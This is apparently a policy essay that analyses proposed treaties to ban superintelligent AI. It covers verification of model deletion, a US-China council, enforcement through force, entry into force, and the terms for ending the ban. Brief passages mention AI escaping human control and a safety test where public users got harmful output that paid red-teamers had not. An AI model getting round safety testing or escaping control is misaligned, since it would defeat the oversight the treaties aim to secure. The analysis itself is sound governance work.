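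Verifying that a state has deleted its models is much harder than verifying that it has destroyed its chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors can count shells and watch a furnace, and a state that has burned its nerve agent no longer has it. A model is a file, and one with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. An inspector could watch a company erase that drive but could not prove that nobody had made a copy. A state could not keep a promise to eliminate models whose weights are already public. The promise would be more realistic for other models, because fewer people have had access to them and any of those people could report a hidden copy.

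Anyone who kept a copy of the model could probably run it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion weights compressed to one byte each need about 1,000. A hidden copy could therefore run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, though it could serve only a few users at a time. A company would need a large data center to offer the model to millions of people, and inspectors could see what was running there.

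A ban on running the old models in large facilities would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on keeping the files. It could take effect gradually, with a deadline for withdrawing each model above the limit from service. The ban would remove most of A's commercial advantage without requiring inspectors to prove that a file no longer exists. It would still rely on methods for checking what chips are doing, which MIRI's team describes as being at an early stage.

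### What latecomers would lose

Governments outside the United States and China already complain about their position in AI. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, writes that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, delegates warned that advanced computing was becoming concentrated in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). That month, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to help developing countries build up their own AI. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of the capacity in shared commercial data centers and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent, according to World Bank figures cited in Huxiu's *从人工智能"时代之问"到29国签署协定，全球AI治理要防的不只是机器失控* (2026).

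The same column argues that countries are divided by whether they can become builders of AI as well as users, and a freeze would make that division permanent. One objection to a freeze is that a latecomer would give up growth from the industry it might have built. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries outside the two leaders could produce competitive models by pooling their computing. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would end that plan.

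Another objection is that a latecomer would have to rent its most capable AI from companies in a few countries, which could raise prices or cut off service. It could buy chips fairly freely, since the MIRI draft presumes approval for sales between parties. But the machines that make chips would need case-by-case approval from the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, so a country without a chip industry would struggle to start one. Latecomers may also suspect that the leaders designed the freeze to stay ahead, as India suspected of the test ban.

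The main reply is that everyone shares the danger. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defense secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Scher adds that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its owner too. This answers a latecomer that accepts the risk is serious but claims a right to build superintelligence because others might. It does not explain why a state that already has powerful models may keep them when a latecomer may not build its own. If those models are safe enough to run, the danger of superintelligence is a weak reason to forbid the latecomer a model of the same size, unless its attempt would risk producing something more dangerous.

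Supporters can also offer access to existing AI. The draft lets members run existing models and buy chips, although Article XIII gives them no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Many capable models are free to download. This partly answers the objection about growth, because farmers, hospitals and small companies can gain a great deal from AI built by others. Access would not replace the lost industry, and it makes dependence worse, since the more a country relies on a foreign model, the more it would suffer if the owner withdrew it.

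The leaders would also give up the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and leading companies would have to abandon models they are spending vast sums to build. This is the best answer to suspicion about the leaders' motives. They still want to train larger models, so Marín Bosch's complaint about the test ban, that advanced countries ban what they no longer need, does not fit AI. But their sacrifice would not help a latecomer's economy grow or make it less dependent, and the leaders would keep the models they already have.

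None of these replies answers the objection about dependence, so the treaty would have to address it. It could oblige any party that keeps models above the limit to offer all other parties access on the same terms, with a right of appeal if an owner refuses. The treaty would need to define clearly when a refusal is lawful, to avoid a dispute like the one over export controls under the CWC. Even then, B would depend on A for access unless A handed over copies of its models or took them out of service.

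## Deciding who runs, enforces and lifts an AI prohibition

Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans superintelligence for every party, but later articles name the United States and China and give them powers that no other party has. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves council seats for regions and for states with large chemical industries, without naming any state. A treaty that imposes the same ban on every party can therefore still bring back a class of privileged states through its institutions.

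### A council of two

The draft sets up an Executive Council, which makes policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints a Director-General to head the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. The Council "initially" consists of the United States and China, which can admit other members if both agree. It acts by consensus, and either member may veto the technical body's decisions. The parties have no general conference. They may send the Council recommendations, and it may invite some of them to join its discussions as non-voting participants.

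Suppose India suspects that an American company has hidden a data center. India may ask for a challenge inspection, but the United States can block it in the Council. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council votes to stop it. Article XI of the AI treaty requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the complaint, the Council can rule that the state broke the treaty, order it to give up chips and call for sanctions. The article provides no court and does not bar an accused member from voting, so the United States and China could each also block a finding against itself.

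The two governments would also supervise training everywhere. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. Either could refuse, and the draft sets no deadline and offers no appeal. The technical body would pass everything it learned about the project to both governments, whose companies might compete with the university. American and Chinese inspectors could also stop training runs in each other's countries, but no Brazilian inspector could stop a run in either.

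Only Council members pay for the technical body. This spares poor countries the expense, but the two governments that can dismiss the Director-General also provide the body's entire budget. Under the UN scale of assessments, which the OPCW uses, they would provide a little over 40 percent of it.

The amendment clause weakens equality more than any other provision. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for everyone once the Council agrees to it. The United States and China could rewrite Article IV to let themselves train larger models while keeping the old limit for everyone else. A party that objected could only withdraw, and would then have to remove or disable all its larger chip clusters. Drafters could prevent this by requiring every party's consent to any change that gives some parties a higher limit than others.

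### Leverage, speed and distrust

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same ban but an elected council, so the ban does not depend on a two-member council.

| | Scher and colleagues | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
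| Most council decisions | Both must agree | A majority, with no vetoes |
| Body of all parties | None | Yearly conference, one vote each |
| Who approves monitored training | An American and a Chinese inspector | The treaty's agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
| Who pays | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's |
| Who can amend the treaty | The council | All parties together |

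Scher and colleagues defend their design partly on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, so it has to suit both, and that together the two could bring in nearly every other country. They leave the Council's final membership to negotiation and expect other powerful states to seek seats. They are right that both countries are indispensable, but that does not mean the two must run the treaty alone. The United States and Russia declared about 94 percent of the world's chemical weapons, but neither has a veto on the CWC's council, and Russia has lost its seat. The draft's commentary also compares its Council to the "NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and has 35 members and no vetoes.

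The leaders may still insist on more than they accepted in 1993, because AI matters much more to them than chemical weapons did. A compromise would reserve some seats, without a veto, for the states with the most computing capacity, measured at fixed intervals.

Speed is a weaker reason for a council of two. AI changes quickly, and two governments can amend a text faster than fifteen, but both drafts already let the Director-General tighten the training limits at once, for thirty days, if waiting would be dangerous. The elected council would then have 24 hours to seek consensus before deciding by majority. In the council of two, a single refusal would end the emergency limit after thirty days, so two rivals may well deadlock more often than fifteen states that vote.

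Majority voting could also make the training limit too easy to raise. The elected council needs ten members present, so six votes could be enough. If supporters of the ban are right about the risk, six governments seeking faster economic growth should not be able to raise the limit. The treaty could require a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten one.

The best argument for American and Chinese inspectors is that neither government would rely on an international agency's word about data centers in the other's country. That distrust justifies having each inspect the other, though it less clearly justifies giving both a veto over training in a third country such as Brazil. Either might fear that the other was running a secret project through a friendly country, but a right to observe any monitored run and raise objections with the agency would address most of that fear.

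The draft also permits lighter physical inspection at sites that matter for national security, such as military data centers. According to its commentary, this could hurt the agreement if other states thought it unfair. Any party may ask for lighter inspection, though the states with the most secret computing would benefit most.

### States that never consented

The draft is much harder on outsiders than the CWC, which restricts trade in certain chemicals. Sales of AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to a country outside the treaty would be refused by default. Selling outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in nearly all phones and laptops, would need the technical body's approval. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, but the commentary suggests that members could cut that off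 too. Scher and colleagues describe the right to own and make chips as an incentive to join.

Members can mostly choose whom they trade with. Article XII goes further and authorizes "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, when there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence or is about to start. These can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Members promise not to retaliate.

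A non-member state has made no such promise, and members can give up their own protection against attack but not a non-member's. Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept a right to act first against an imminent attack, but others reject even that. The Security Council could lawfully authorize force, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

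*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case for using force anyway. It argues that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because its own people would die too. If some government tried regardless, military action could be justified to save everyone else. This is a serious answer to the complaint about consent, since people in other countries would not have consented to the outsider's experiment either. But the argument holds only if the danger is as great as supporters think and someone trustworthy can establish what the outsider is doing.

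The same page cites the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran belonged to the NPT, as did Iraq and Syria when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and nobody has bombed their nuclear plants to stop them. Past attacks have hit weaker states inside the treaty, and a clause that lets every party attack would in practice serve the few that are able to.

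Under Article XII, the attacking state decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. The Council reviews the attack afterward, and since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike. The rule would be fairer if an elected body had to confirm the evidence before anyone used force, except in a real emergency, and if states involved in the dispute could not vote.

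Leaving the treaty would also be hard. A party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the CWC, and must use that year to get rid of its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it seemed to be pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop a state from joining, building up a chip industry and then leaving. But a state that never joins may keep the chips it already owns, so a cautious government with a large stock might decide that staying out is safer. The United States has the same formal duty to give up its chips if it leaves, but it is hard to see who would take them.

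### Bringing an AI treaty into force

Neither draft specifies when the treaty would become binding. Parties have 120 days from that date to register their chip clusters, and the date also determines which models are old enough for people to keep using. Drafters have at least three options for setting it, all with some precedent in the chemical weapons and test-ban talks.

| Rule | Who could block it | If the United States and China stay out |
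|---|---|---|
| Any 65 states | No single state | The treaty starts but does not bind the leading developers |
| Every state on a list of capable states | Any state on the list | The treaty never starts |
| Any 65 states, including the United States and China | The United States or China | The treaty never starts |

The CWC needed only a set number of ratifications to take effect, whichever countries they came from, and the approaching start date helped persuade the US Senate to approve it. An AI treaty that took effect without the leading AI countries would have less leverage. Its members would limit their own developers while American and Chinese companies carried on, and by its supporters' own reasoning, most of the danger would remain.

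The supply of chips could give such a treaty some power. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies, most of them South Korean, dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined, the rules on outsiders would require them to refuse by default to sell these machines and memory to the United States and China, which in theory would put enormous pressure on both. But the Netherlands and South Korea depend on the United States for their security, and they would probably stay out of the treaty rather than apply that pressure. A treaty without the United States and China could still train inspectors and test ways of monitoring chips, much as the CTBT's organization built its monitoring network while the ban was not yet in force.

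Requiring every state on a list of capable states to ratify would repeat the test ban's mistake, because each added state could block the treaty. If each state independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 90 percent for two states, 60 percent for ten, and 10 percent for 44, the number on the test ban's list. In practice, one refusal can easily cause others, which makes a long list worse.

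Choosing which states to list would also be hard. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware, but China would never accept Taiwan as a listed state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the treaty and admit inspectors without signing it, as it does for nuclear inspections. Any list would go out of date within a few years as more countries learned to train large models.

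The third rule seems best, with some protection against delay. It lets either the United States or China hold out for better terms, and neither has ratified the test ban in 30 years. US ratification also needs two-thirds of the Senate. But a treaty without both countries would not achieve its main purpose, so little is lost by requiring them to ratify before it takes effect. This also harms equality less than naming them in the article on the Council, because their power to block the treaty would end once it took effect, while a permanent veto would last as long as the treaty.

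To limit the wait, the registers and the inspectorate could begin work after 65 ratifications, while the limits on training would start only once both leading states had joined. Those two states could deposit their ratifications on the same day, so that neither had to go first. The treaty could also set a date after which the other ratifiers might meet to decide whether to apply the limits without them.

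### What governments said in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI risks several times in 2026, but neither government endorsed a common limit on training. At a summit in September they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which called the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council's, which called them a dialogue on AI. Both gave the purpose as to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

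In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would keep competing but had to cooperate to reduce risks. The talks in Shenzhen were to cover shared testing methods and a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed there that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Meanwhile, new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

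Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks. So far that has proved right. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible six-stage path to their treaty. The first stage is joint declarations and monitoring, the second is secure channels and exchanges of information, and the third is agreed limits. The two governments have started on the first two stages.

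China has shown little enthusiasm for proposals to slow AI development. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper good governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). The next day he said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Beijing does not dismiss the risk, since Guo also called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control.

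This position seems to fit an elected council better than a council of two, even though China would be one of the two. China also presents itself as a defender of poorer countries. At a workshop in Beijing that drew participants from 37 countries, an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolize AI, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). But governments do not always follow their slogans, and China has been willing to deal with Washington directly.

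China sells AI to developing countries and would hold a veto under the MIRI draft, so its statements are not a reliable guide to what those countries want. The delegates in Shanghai in July and the 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization mostly wanted access to computing power and skills. A cap on training would work against that aim unless it came with guaranteed access. Vashistha's complaint that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is governed would apply even more strongly to a treaty that two governments could amend alone.

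### Who decides that the ban can end

Scher and colleagues intend their ban to be temporary, though it could last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a global, monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously. The treaty's articles contain none of these conditions and set no end date, so the United States and China would decide together when to relax it, and either could keep it in force.

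Finke examined how such a ban might end and surveyed eight international agreements, including the NPT and the Washington Naval Treaty. None of them specifies how to tell when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Finke imagines a five-year agreement among the NATO states and China that limits training computation and then raises the limit in steps. During those five years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the ban by two years or let it end.

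These proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree.

| Proposal | Who must agree to relax the ban | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | The ban continues |
| The book's draft, for a change to the treaty itself | All parties | The ban continues |
| Finke | All parties | The ban ends after five years, unless they agree to extend it |

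If the ban continues by default, one state can keep it in place, perhaps to protect the lead it had when the ban began, but if it ends by default, a state that wants to race only has to withhold agreement and wait. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems unlikely, the parties could name a smaller group whose consent is enough. That would make progress easier but again divide the parties into two classes. The parties could also continue the ban for fixed periods and let a large majority of all parties relax it, so that neither a single holdout nor a deadlock decides the outcome.

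The conditions for lifting the ban can favor some states. Finke points out that if the ban could end only after the start of a global AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing to take part. Companies might prepare for the ban's expiry and lobby against renewal, and a state that wanted to prolong the ban might stage harmful incidents.

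Safety tests can also mislead. In one example Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A government with few AI experts would struggle to judge such evidence and would have to trust the countries that produced it. An expert panel from many countries would help if it had full access to the systems.

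Finke would also let a party leave on four months' notice, because builders have finished a frontier data center in about that time and members should be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. This leaves every government freer than the MIRI draft, which requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of chips, but it most benefits a country that already has the chips to start training the day it leaves.

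### Who may build first

Even if all the parties agreed to end the ban, they would have to decide who could build the next generation of AI. The simplest rule would raise the limit for all of them on the same day. If it rose from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, then on MIRI's assumptions about chip performance, a country with 100,000 H100s could reach the new limit in about 12 days, while a country with 1,000 would need more than three years. This equal rule would give the country with more chips a lead of about three years, which might be decisive with superintelligence.

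The parties could instead license each project that passed a safety inspection. Any country could apply, but companies that had kept their old models running through the ban would know more about controlling such systems and would probably pass first.

A single international project would avoid a race between countries. Scher and colleagues discuss one as a possible condition for relaxing the ban, as does Finke. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the old limits, and warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single state. Its governing body would then matter more than any other institution in the treaty. If the Council of two controlled the project, the United States and China would jointly own the most powerful technology, and the other parties would have given up the right to build their own.

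Those parties would have more leverage before signing, while the leaders still wanted their membership. They could insist that the treaty require an elected board for any such project and give every party access, on the same terms, to what it produced. But the MIRI draft's amendment clause would let the United States and China later remove both guarantees without the other parties' consent.
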